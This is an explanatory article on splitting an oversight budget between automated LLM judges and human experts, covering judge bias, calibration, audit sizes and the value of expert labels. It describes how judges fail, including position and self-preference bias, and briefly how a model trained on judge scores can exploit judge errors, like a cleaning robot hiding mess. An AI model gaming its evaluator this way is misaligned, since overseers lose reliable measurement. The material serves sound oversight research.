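# Allocating oversight between cheap automated judges and costly human experts

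## Two sources of feedback with different prices and accuracy

An automated judge is a language model, or a model trained for the purpose, that scores or compares an AI system's outputs. Developers use automated judges alongside human experts, who do the same job more slowly and at a far higher price. The ratings help developers compare models, decide whether a model is ready for release and, during training, reward some outputs over others. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many ratings to buy from each source and which outputs each should rate.

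A judge receives material such as a question and a chatbot's answer, often with a rubric (a list of grading criteria), and returns a verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, named the practice and studied three versions of it: picking the better of two answers, scoring one answer alone, and grading an answer against a reference solution. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Developers took this result as a reason to automate evaluation. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of judge verdicts to compare models, to provide rewards in reinforcement learning (training a model on scores of its own outputs), and to filter synthetic training data.

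Experts still set the standard that the judge is supposed to apply. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 patient consultations from an international medical benchmark to Japanese practice. Physicians reviewed and revised the 1,022 grading criteria, most of which a language model had drafted. They also graded a small set of answers, producing 997 reference verdicts. An automated grader then applied the criteria to three answers per consultation from each of 18 models, producing about 55,000 verdicts in total.

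### Why neither source is enough

Paying physicians for those 55,000 verdicts, and again for the next batch of models, would have been unaffordable. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts human evaluation at $5 a judgment and $50,000 an iteration, which implies 10,000 judgments per iteration. Specialists cost more, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues needed about 200 person-hours to label the feedback that five language models had written on 366 faulty student programs.

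Automated judges cost almost nothing compared with human experts, though their prices vary widely. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran several judges over the same 5,003 items. Judging them all cost about 6 cents with Jev, a classifier-like judge that returns probabilities and writes no text, and about $20, or 0.4 cents a verdict, with the most expensive of three ordinary language-model judges.

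Automated judges err systematically. In the programming study, Jain and colleagues had 14 language models check one another's feedback. The judges typically approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This failure has little effect on overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time without catching any mistakes.

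Automated judges do much better on some other tasks. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader matched the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 verdicts about clinical answers. Individual physicians matched a reference derived from their colleagues 92.3% of the time on average. These results probably differ from those of the programming study because checking an answer against a written criterion is easier than noticing an error that nobody has described.

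A judge can agree closely with experts and still be biased. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine judges with ten physicians. The best judge came close to the physicians' own level of agreement, with a Cohen's kappa (which measures agreement beyond chance) of 0.694 against 0.709. Yet five of the judges had also written answers, and four of those five rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did. On the hardest questions, the median physician abstained from 14% of ratings, while seven of the nine judges abstained from about 0.5% or fewer across all questions, so abstentions give the overseer little warning of where a judge is unreliable.

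Expert labels can also differ from the truth. Two physicians grading the same items for Hisada and colleagues agreed on only 75.6% of them. The overseer still has good reasons to choose expert labels as the target. *Fidelity* means how closely a source of ratings tracks that target.

### Oversight as a matter of quantity

The idea of combining the two sources is older than language-model judges. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered a designer who knows the right objective, or can at least consult a human about it, but cannot do so often. For an office-cleaning robot, the real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for several hours. Training has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can satisfy by hiding the mess. They suggested combining a few evaluations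 of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy, and learning when the proxy is reliable. As a test, they proposed showing a learning system its reward on only a random 10% of attempts, to see whether it would learn nearly as fast as with full feedback.

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, extended this to oversight in general. Shlegeris thinks the more central case is an AI system that takes far too many actions for a human to study each one closely, though a human could assess any single action given enough time. People often picture a system whose actions no human could understand. In Shlegeris's case, the overseer must set a budget per action, which determines how subtle a problem the overseer can catch. With 1,000 hours of expert time and 100,000 actions, each action gets an average of 36 seconds. Better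 techniques improve the quality of oversight without using more human time.

He concedes that the distinction disappears for sufficiently subtle actions, where a proper review would cost more than the entire project. He sets those cases aside because he expects much of the risk to come from early systems not far above human ability. He offers no measurements to support this, and calls for research on how the quality of human review changes with the resources behind it. Treating oversight as a question of how much expert review to buy only makes sense if experts can supply a trustworthy label at some price. Otherwise, the automated judge has no reliable label to match.

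Engineers have worked on the purchasing problem for decades under the name of multi-fidelity methods. In turbulent flow, a direct simulation resolves the motion down to the smallest eddies but takes a great deal of computation, while faster models average much of that motion away. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) describes the common approach, which is to run a fast approximation many times for speed and the accurate model a few times to guarantee the result. Using the approximation alone leaves an error of unknown size. The survey groups the methods by how they use the accurate runs. These runs can improve the fast model or be combined with its outputs in a joint estimate, or the fast model can serve as a filter for deciding when an accurate run is worthwhile. An overseer can likewise tune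 the judge on expert labels, adjust an average of judge scores with a few expert labels, or escalate, which means sending a case to an expert after seeing the judge's score. The survey covers only computational models, but it lists expert opinion among the information sources to which the methods might be extended. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) has since applied the idea to language-model judges, with a weaker judge as the cheap source and a check against reference labels as the expensive one.

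### The quantities, in a medical example

Write H for the expert label on an output and G for the judge score on the same output. Now take an invented case. A model answers medical questions, and each answer either passes (1) or fails (0). A physician's rating costs $20 and a judge's $0.10, so the *cost ratio* is 0.005 and one physician rating buys 200 judge scores. Physicians pass 80% of the answers. The judge agrees with them on 90% of the good answers and on 90% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

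| | Judge passes (G = 1) | Judge fails (G = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician passes (H = 1) | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Physician fails (H = 0) | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

*Bias* is the average of G minus H. The judge passes 74% of the answers and the physicians pass 80%, so the bias is −0.06. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general rule that the judge's pass rate equals the share of good answers times the rate at which the judge passes them, plus the share of bad answers times the rate at which it passes those. Here that is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, but there are four times as many good ones, so it wrongly fails more answers than it wrongly passes. With a weaker model, the bias can become positive. If physicians passed only 30% of the answers, the same judge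 would pass 34%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a general pattern in which raw judge scores are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones.

The *residual* for a case is H minus G. It is 0 on 900 of the answers, +1 on the 80 good answers the judge failed, and −1 on the 20 bad answers it passed. Its average, 0.06, is the bias with the sign reversed.

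*Variance* is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. For pass/fail ratings with pass rate p, it equals p(1 − p), which gives 0.16 for the physicians' labels and about 0.19 for the judge's scores. The residual has a smaller variance, about 0.096.

*Mean squared error* is the average squared distance from the target, and it combines the other two:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

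Suppose the overseer wants to estimate the model's true pass rate and spends the whole budget on one source, rating answers drawn at random. With n physician labels, the mean squared error is 0.16/n. With n judge scores, it is 0.0036 + 0.1924/n, where the first term comes from the judge's bias and doesn't shrink as n grows. For $100, the overseer can buy five physician labels, with a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 18 percentage points, or 1,000 judge scores, with a typical error of 6 points. For $10,000, the typical error falls to 1.8 points with physicians but stays at about 6 with the judge. The two sources are equally accurate at a budget of roughly $880, and the judge is more accurate below that. A mixture can beat both, depending on how the overseer splits the money.

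*Correlation* (ρ) measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square, ρ², is the share of the variation in H that G accounts for linearly. In the medical example, ρ is 0.73 and ρ² is 0.53. Correlation is separate from bias. A judge that takes exactly one point off every essay has a bias of −1 but a ρ² of 1, and anyone who knows about the missing point can correct the scores completely by adding it back. If a judge instead ignores the medical answers and passes 80% of them at random, it has no bias, but its ρ² is 0 and no correction can make its scores useful.

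Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests from simulations that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. These are rules of thumb for statistical tests on small samples and may not apply to other uses. Collecting more labels does little to make up for a bad judge. *The RAT* (2026) examined whether judge labels could supplement 200 human-annotated samples from a question-answering task. The judge passed so many wrong answers that each label carried little information, and even large numbers of them could not replace a modest amount of human annotation.

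### Noise that averages out and bias that stays

Some of a judge's error is random, so the same answer can get a different score each time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) puts the 95% margin of error of a single score at ±1.2 points on a ten-point scale. If repeated scores are independent, averaging four of them cuts the margin to ±0.6, and averaging sixteen cuts it to ±0.3.

Repeating a judgment does not correct an error that recurs every time. Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on 65% of the pairs and chose whichever answer came first on another 30%. Repeating the comparisons in the same order would only have made that preference look more certain. Swapping the order cancels this bias, but not others. Stronger judges are less affected by order. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026),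 reversing the order changed 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of those from the strongest family.

If the judge's 10% error rate in the medical example came from random variation between requests, the majority verdict of three requests would be right 97% of the time, for 30 cents. If it came from gaps in the judge's medical knowledge, as the example assumes, all three requests would return the same wrong verdict. Asking different judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges often make the same ones.

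### Four purposes for a label

The best division of money also depends on what the labels are for. When a label decides a single case, such as whether to show a particular answer to a patient, the judge's average accuracy matters less than the chance that a physician would overturn that verdict. Physicians would fail 20 of the 740 answers that the judge passes (2.7%) and pass 80 of the 260 that it fails (31%). A physician's review is therefore far more likely to change the outcome when the judge fails an answer, although the few bad answers that it passes may do more harm.

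An overseer who is measuring a model wants an accurate average, so no individual verdict matters much. Physician labels are worth their price mainly because they reveal the automated judge's bias.

Choosing among systems depends on differences between their scores, so a bias that affects all candidates alike does less damage. The medical judge would give two models with true pass rates of 80% and 85% scores of 74% and 78%, which shrinks the gap but keeps the order. If the weaker model also gained 8 points from self-preference, the low end of what Philipp and colleagues measured, it would score 82% and be wrongly chosen. Uneven bias can remain even when the judging is done carefully. Arawjo averaged six judges' scores on 860 student essays about four topics. The averaged scores showed "substantial agreement" with human raters, but they still differed highly significantly between topics (p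 = 0.00019), while the human ratings showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

Training needs the most labels, and it is the only use in which the labels change what they measure. A model that learns from a judge's scores also learns the judge's errors, and an error that barely affects the average score can become the easiest route to a high reward, as with the robot and the hidden mess. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges as sources of training reward and found that changing the judge substantially changed the quality of the resulting model. The right number of expert labels for training is unsettled. Shlegeris points out that if larger models learn from fewer examples, developers may do best to buy many fewer labels than they do now and pay much more for each. Labels also need to arrive quickly, because training that updates a model as it goes works worse when they are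 late.

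## Checking the judge against experts, at the start and as models change

The medical example assumed numbers that no overseer has at the start, such as how often the judge passes a bad answer. To get them, the overseer runs a pilot study in which experts and the judge rate the same outputs. The results apply only to that judge, that group of experts and that kind of output, so the overseer has to repeat part of the study when any of these changes.

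### Running the pilot

The overseer first decides which experts the judge should match, on which question and scale, and who settles disagreements. Narrow questions are safer than broad ones. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes an earlier mental-health study in which judges and human raters hardly agreed, perhaps because the study used a 10-point scale and very broad criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion. It cites a comparison in which even the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

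Next, the overseer draws a random sample of the outputs the judge will later score. The sample should cover every model of interest. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge and eight trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items, but all the responses came from one model, and the paper warns against assuming the same result for others. Other ways of choosing cases can be more efficient than random sampling. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues tried seven in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* and improved the precision of one agreement measure by up to 41%. A random sample is still the simplest start because its unweighted averages are unbiased.

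The experts and the judge then rate the sample without seeing each other's verdicts, since an expert who has read a confident verdict may go along with it. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians labelled 50 responses without seeing the model's name or any machine verdict.

The overseer can calculate the bias and ρ² directly from the paired ratings. For pass/fail ratings, the overseer also calculates the *true positive rate*, the share of answers the experts passed that the judge also passes, and the *false positive rate*, the share of answers the experts failed that the judge passes. During the pilot, the overseer should also record the actual cost of each rating, including the time experts spent learning the rubric and settling disputes.

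Suppose the pilot in the medical example covers 200 answers. The physicians cost $4,000 and the judge $20. If the sample matches the true rates, the overseer estimates the bias at −6 points, with a 95% margin of about ±4 points, and the true positive rate at 90%, with a margin of about ±5 points. The false positive rate matters most for safety but is the least certain of the three estimates, at 10% with a margin of about ±9 points, because only about 40 of the answers are bad.

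Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a way to use such a small pilot. They turn the counts into a credible interval for each error rate, a range that contains the rate with a chosen probability. If a pilot has 20 bad answers and the judge passes two, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 30%. They then estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using a small expert-labelled sample and a large judge-only one, and keep the error rates within their 75% intervals. The intervals narrow as labels accumulate. The method cut mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped cases by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

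### What experts cost and how closely judges match them

The price of an expert label depends mostly on reading time. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 business experts to write 413 management problems and grade six models' answers to them. An expert took about five hours to grade the six answers to one problem, or 50 minutes an answer. Two experts graded every answer, for a total of more than 4,000 hours. The project paid early-career rates. At an assumed $25 an hour, each label would cost about $21, close to the $20 in the medical example. At the $500 an hour that *Metric Match* cites for oncologists, $20 would pay for less than two and a half minutes of an oncologist's time.

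Judges in these fields match experts moderately well. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), two separate groups of 90 and 45 physicians marked whether answers to 250 Chinese clinical cases met written criteria. On 82,500 held-out decisions, a judge using GPT-5.1 scored 0.76 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.78, and the project's own judge scored 0.83, so paying for a bigger judge would not have improved accuracy here. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), physicians used the judge's rubrics to score 150 clinical notes written by three models. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the rubric, so ρ² ranged from 0.44 to 0.74.

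The figures for law are similar. *BenGER* (2026) compared a judge with blinded reviewers of German legal answers. The judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average (a ρ² of 0.58), and its bias was almost zero. The reviewers disagreed widely, with the highest and lowest marks for the same answer differing by 24 points on average. For *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 randomly chosen appeal cases. Their rank correlation with the judge was 0.77 on the verdict but only 0.45 on the consistency of the facts, so a single overall figure would have hidden the weaker agreement on facts.

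### Why high agreement can mislead

Two raters can agree on most cases and still produce very different averages. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The human raters were two of the paper's authors, who checked the answers against official ones and needed no legal training. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge failed an answer that the humans passed (10.8% of all answers, against 0.9% the other way). As a result, GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.1% according to the judge and 72.0% according to the humans. These figures give the judge a ρ² of 0.57.

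Agreement also doesn't show how a judge's usefulness changes as the model improves. Suppose the model in the medical example improves and physicians now pass 95% of its answers. The judge still recognises 90% of the good answers and 90% of the bad ones.

| | Current model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians pass | 80% | 95% |
| Judge passes | 74% | 86% |
| Bias | −6 points | −9 points |
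| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| ρ² | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Share of the judge's fails that physicians would pass | 31% | 68% |

The true gain is 15 points, but the judge measures a gain of only 12. When a judge's error rates are fixed, every change it measures in the pass rate is the true change multiplied by the difference between its true positive rate and its false positive rate, which is 0.8 here. ρ² falls by half because so few bad answers are left that most of the answers the judge fails are now good ones. As in the programming study, a judge that passed everything would have higher agreement (95%) than this one.

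Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, falls in the table, and researchers interpret that differently. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) treats raw agreement as the misleading figure, since it was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) deliberately omits kappa because it collapses when almost all the labels are the same, even if the raters rarely disagree. That collapse is informative for someone buying labels, because ρ² falls with it and judge scores become a poorer substitute for expert labels. The true and false positive rates are a better guide to whether the judge itself has changed, because they stay the same when only the share of good answers changes.

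Agreement among judges is even weaker evidence. In *MedRealMM* (2026), three judges from different developers gave average scores within 3% of one another on 1,797 criteria, but physicians awarded points more readily than the judges did. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of the two clinicians. The direction of the bias is hard to guess without expert labels, and some measures of agreement can't detect a constant bias. In *MedHELM* (2025), 20 clinicians and a panel of models scored the same responses, but the analysis put every rater on a common scale before comparing them, which removed differences in leniency.

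### When the experts disagree or are wrong

With a fixed number of expert labels, the overseer can ask several experts about each case or ask one expert about more cases. Suppose *k* experts rate each of *n* cases, and their errors are independent. Then:

variance of the average = (variance between cases + expert error variance / *k*) / *n*

Doubling *k* halves *n*, which leaves the contribution of expert error unchanged but doubles that of the differences between cases. One expert per case is therefore best for estimating an average, as long as new outputs are cheap. Spreading the cases over many experts also helps, because one harsh marker then pulls the average down less.

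It is still worth paying for a second expert's opinion on some of the cases, because otherwise the overseer can't tell whether disagreements in the pilot are the judge's errors or the experts'. The medical judge and a physician would agree on 90% of answers if the judge were perfect and each physician were wrong on a random 10%, but also if the physicians were perfect and the judge were wrong on 10%. Having two physicians rate the same answers would distinguish these situations, because they would agree with each other on 82% of answers in the first and 100% in the second.

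Expert noise also limits ρ². If two experts' scores correlate at 0.5 and their errors are independent, then half the variation in one expert's scores is noise that no judge could predict, so ρ² against that expert can't exceed 0.5. Arnal and colleagues found correlations between experts of 0.52 on a checklist and only 0.29 on a general rubric. On the rubric, even a flawless judge would fall below Arawjo's threshold of 0.4. Averaging two experts' scores raises the limit from 0.29 to about 0.45, so when ρ² is low, the first step may be to get more reliable expert scores rather than a better judge.

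The judge may sometimes be more accurate than a single expert. In the management study, the judge's rankings of the six answers correlated better with individual experts' rankings (0.47 to 0.51) than the experts' rankings did with each other (0.34 to 0.43). Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the judge exaggerating differences. It gave the best model 4.54 out of 5 where the experts gave 4.14, and the worst 2.72 where they gave 3.04. But stretching a scale doesn't change the rankings, so it seems at least as likely that the judge was less noisy than one expert. It would still be the wrong source for absolute scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports a similar pattern. For diagnosis, a panel of models correlated at 0.68 with the original expert panels' scores, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel. However, the second human panel rescored only 30 cases,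 while the models scored 300.

An overseer in this position can pay senior experts to settle the cases where the judge and the expert disagree, without telling them which verdict came from the machine. The senior experts should also review some cases where the two agreed. Otherwise, any error the judge and the expert share stays in the reference labels, and the judge's measured accuracy can only go up. Hisada and colleagues used this kind of adjudication for two physicians. On a balanced accuracy measure, the final reference labels matched one physician at 0.86 and the other at 0.90, while the physicians matched each other at 0.76. Some of the agreement with the reference is automatic, because it keeps every label on which both physicians already agreed.

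### A test for replacing human raters

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a procedure for deciding whether a judge can replace human raters. At least three people rate the same 50 to 100 cases. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the judge each match the remaining people. For example, if physician A is left out and fails an answer that B, C and the judge all pass, the judge wins that case. A tie counts for both sides.

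Over all the cases, this gives the share on which the judge did at least as well as A and the share on which A did at least as well as the judge. The judge counts as beating A if its share is significantly higher than A's share minus a margin, ε, which allows for the higher price of human work. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests at once.

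Whether a judge passes depends heavily on the margin ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, arguing that a larger saving justifies a larger loss of quality. In their experiments, nearly every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and passed when it was above 0.3. A judge that passes against experts may therefore be noticeably worse than they are. Passing shows only that the loss is smaller than the margin the overseer chose, so the overseer still has to justify that margin.

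Skewed labels can mislead this test too. When Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, the model that performed best at rating summaries was a weak one whose scores correlated with human scores at only 0.12. On one of the four qualities, people had given the top mark 89% of the time, and this model also gave it to almost everything. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each quality separately and reweighting the rare labels. Testing qualities separately also showed that models could replace people in judging the colours of skin lesions but struggled with their shape.

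The original test needs the same people to rate every case, which large projects seldom manage. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per case, swaps one for the judge's, and checks that disagreement within the trio rises by no more than 10%. Omar and colleagues ran it with 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 35% of the 201 pairings with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Results varied widely by task, from every judge passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews to none passing on persuasiveness. About 100 cases were usually enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance, because a judge that answers at random can start to pass when agreement falls below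 0.1.

Trying many judges and keeping the best one inflates the results. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested judges on student answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed the original test on 87% of the 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of all 5,787 attempts passed. With roughly 56 attempts per criterion, some of the combinations that passed probably did so by luck. Testing them again on a fresh sample would show which ones.

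A pass also applies only to the kind of output tested. *BenGER* used a version of the test with a single expert as the reference. The judge beat 60% of the human raters on legal answers written by people, which was enough to pass, but it beat none of them on answers written by language models.

### Checking again when the model changes

Developers replace models, rewrite their instructions and train them further, and a model trained on a judge's scores may learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) presents a routine for checking whether an old pilot still applies.

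Landesberg and Narayan took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and collected responses from five *policies*, meaning a model together with its instructions. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were an identical copy, the same model with different instructions, a much larger Llama model, and a version told to give poor and confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano served as the cheap judge. GPT-5 stood in for the expert and scored every response, so they could check their estimate for each policy against the right answer. For 25,000 responses, the judge cost $3.50 and GPT-5 cost $55, a 16-fold difference. Human experts cost far more. They may also disagree with the judge in ways that GPT-5 doesn't, since both models come from OpenAI, so the experiment tests the statistics more than it tests how well judges agree with people.

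The routine starts with calibration. The overseer buys both a cheap and an expensive rating for a small share of the base policy's responses, then fits a curve that predicts the expensive score from the cheap one. The curve may bend but never slopes downwards. A second version also accounts for response length, because judges tend to favour long answers. The overseer then applies the curve to the cheap scores of all the other responses.

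Without calibration, the judge's averages were precise but wrong. In 50 repetitions, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 0% of the time. In the medical example, 5,000 judge scores would give a pass rate of 74%, plus or minus 1.2 points, when the true rate is 80%. Calibration cut the typical error by 72%. When Landesberg and Narayan also added the average residual from the labelled cases and allowed for uncertainty in the calibration curve, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

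Rankings were affected much less. Raw judge scores put 91% of pairs of policies in the right order, and calibrated scores 94%. With 5,000 prompts and expensive labels for 5% of the base policy's responses, this rose to 99%, for a total of $4.05 instead of $55. Four of the ten pairs included the deliberately bad policy, which makes the task easier than choosing between good candidates. The $4.05 also excludes later audits. Savings this large may not carry over to human experts, because ρ² limits how many labels a judge can save.

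The overseer then audits the curve for each new policy by buying some expensive labels and testing whether the mean residual, now the expensive score minus the calibrated one, is zero. If it is, the old curve still gives the right average. The copy, the larger model and the version with different instructions all passed. The unhelpful policy failed, with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the calibrated judge overrated it by an average of 31 points. Landesberg and Narayan recommend fitting a new curve after a failure, or else not reporting an absolute score. In a separate experiment on code, the test also showed that GPT-4o-mini overrated its own work by 6.5 points.

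The unhelpful policy was easy to catch, but a judge can pass the test while overrating one kind of answer and underrating another, because the errors can cancel out to a mean of zero. Checking the residuals separately at different score levels would reveal some of these errors. The judge can also drift, so the test is worth repeating over time even when the model stays the same. If the overseer switches to a new version of the judge, the check takes little extra work, because the new version can score outputs that experts have already labelled.

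Experts need to label new responses each time the model changes. Landesberg and Narayan tried to avoid collecting new labels by reweighting the base policy's old responses to resemble another policy's, but the resulting rankings were no better than chance because the old responses contained too few of the kind the new policies typically gave.

A calibration curve can go out of date even when a model's improvement is genuine. In the medical example, the pilot shows that physicians pass 97% of the answers the judge passes and 31% of those it fails. Applying these figures to the improved model gives an estimated pass rate of 88%, but the true rate is 95%. Correcting for the judge's error rates works better here. Subtracting the false positive rate from the judge's 86% pass rate and dividing by 0.8 gives exactly 95%. Landesberg and Narayan saw the same contrast in a test on pairs of responses.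 When they changed the mix of labels in the calibration sample, their own method was off by as much as 14 points and the error-rate correction by less than one. When the samples matched, though, the correction's confidence intervals were nine times wider than their method's. The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, and the results from *BenGER* suggest that they may not.

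### How many labels an audit needs

The size of an audit depends on the smallest shift worth catching. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, when the residuals have a standard deviation of σ, the overseer needs about

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

labels. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. In the medical example, σ is 0.31, so catching a 5-point shift takes about 300 labels, or $6,000 of physicians' time. A 10-point shift needs only 75 labels, while a 2-point shift needs about 1,900. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy, which with these residuals would reliably catch shifts of 12 points at the low end and 6 at the high end.

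These numbers apply only if the overseer already knows the old mean residual precisely. If it comes from a pilot of the same size as the audit, the pilot and the audit each need about 600 labels to catch a 5-point shift. Testing several models also requires more labels per audit, because every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With four models and the stricter threshold that Landesberg and Narayan used, each audit needs about 430 labels instead of 300.

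Calibrating first can greatly reduce the number of expert labels an audit needs. When the medical model improves, the bias in the judge's raw score moves by only 3 points, from −6 to −9, and detecting that change takes about 800 labels. The calibrated score is off by 7 points and its residuals vary less, so about 80 labels are enough, provided that the pilot was large enough to estimate the calibration curve accurately.

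Showing that a failure is rare takes many expert labels. If experts check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no dangerous ones, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean checks, so lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 labels, or $60,000 at the physicians' price. If physicians notice only 70% of dangerous answers, the limit after 300 clean checks rises to about 1.4%.

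An audit of the mean would almost certainly miss such failures. Suppose the judge starts passing a dangerous kind of answer that makes up one in 200 of the model's outputs. The mean residual would move by half a point, which would take about 30,000 labels to detect. A random sample of 300 outputs has a 78% chance of including at least one of these answers, so an expert who reads the individual disagreements may find the problem.

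## Working out whether an expert judgment is worth its price

An audit of 300 labels will usually catch a 5-point shift in the judge's scores. Whether catching the shift is worth $6,000 depends on what the overseer would do about it. If the new model will go into service whatever the experts find, their labels are worth nothing to that decision, however accurate they are.

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer worked out the mathematics for business problems such as whether to accept a batch of machine parts. They complained that statisticians regarded conventional cut-offs such as 5% and 95% with "superstitious awe", when the choice should depend on what each mistake would cost. In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard imagined a construction company bidding for a contract and a clairvoyant who offers to reveal the lowest rival bid. The company should pay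 no more than the amount this knowledge would add to its expected profit.

### Perfect and imperfect information

An overseer who acts now picks the action with the best average result over everything that might be true. An overseer who knew the truth would pick the best action for that truth. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the gap between the two:

EVPI = average result of choosing after learning the truth − best average result of choosing now

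A real study reveals only some evidence about the truth. To value it, the overseer goes through the possible findings, works out the best action after each one, and weights the results by how likely each finding is. This gives the *expected value of sample information* (EVSI):

EVSI = average result of choosing after seeing the findings − best average result of choosing now

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average gain from a study across its possible findings. A finding that leaves the choice unchanged adds nothing to this average. EVSI can't be negative, because the overseer is free to ignore the study, and it can't exceed the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). The study's net gain is its EVSI minus its price. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest calculating EVPI first. It is usually easier to calculate than EVSI, and any study that costs more than EVPI can be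 ruled out.

### A single answer

Suppose passing a bad answer costs $1,000, blocking a good one costs $50, and an expert who is always right charges $20. The first two costs are measured against the right choice, so passing a good answer or blocking a bad one costs nothing. Raiffa and Schlaifer call a cost measured this way an *opportunity loss*. It is often easier to estimate than the full profit from each action, because costs that are the same for both actions cancel.

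Let *p* be the probability that the answer is bad. Passing it loses 1000*p* on average, and blocking it loses 50(1 − *p*). Without an expert, the overseer takes the smaller of these losses. The expert removes that loss, so

value of the expert = the smaller of 1000*p* and 50(1 − *p*)

The overseer should buy the expert judgment when this exceeds $20. The first amount exceeds $20 when *p* is above 2%, and the second when *p* is below 60%.

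| Chance the answer is bad | Best choice without the expert | Value of the expert | Net gain at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Pass | $10 | −$10 |
| 2.7% | Pass | $27 | $7 |
| 4.8% | Either | $48 | $28 |
| 20% | Block | $40 | $20 |
| 50% | Block | $25 | $5 |
| 69% | Block | $15 | −$5 |

An expert judgment is worth most when the answer has a 4.8% chance of being bad, because passing and blocking then have the same expected loss. At 50%, it is less certain whether the answer is good, but blocking is so much safer that the choice is fairly clear. The cases a judge is least certain about are therefore not always the ones to escalate.

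For other prices, let *M* be the loss from passing a bad answer, *B* the loss from blocking a good one and *c* the expert's fee. The expert's judgment is worth buying when *p* lies between *c*/*M* and 1 − *c*/*B*. Its value is highest at *p* = *B*/(*M* + *B*), where it is worth *MB*/(*M* + *B*), or $47.62 in this example. If a bad answer cost $100,000, answers with as little as a 0.02% chance of being bad would be worth checking, but the expert's judgment would still never be worth more than $50, because that is the most the overseer could lose by blocking the answer instead.

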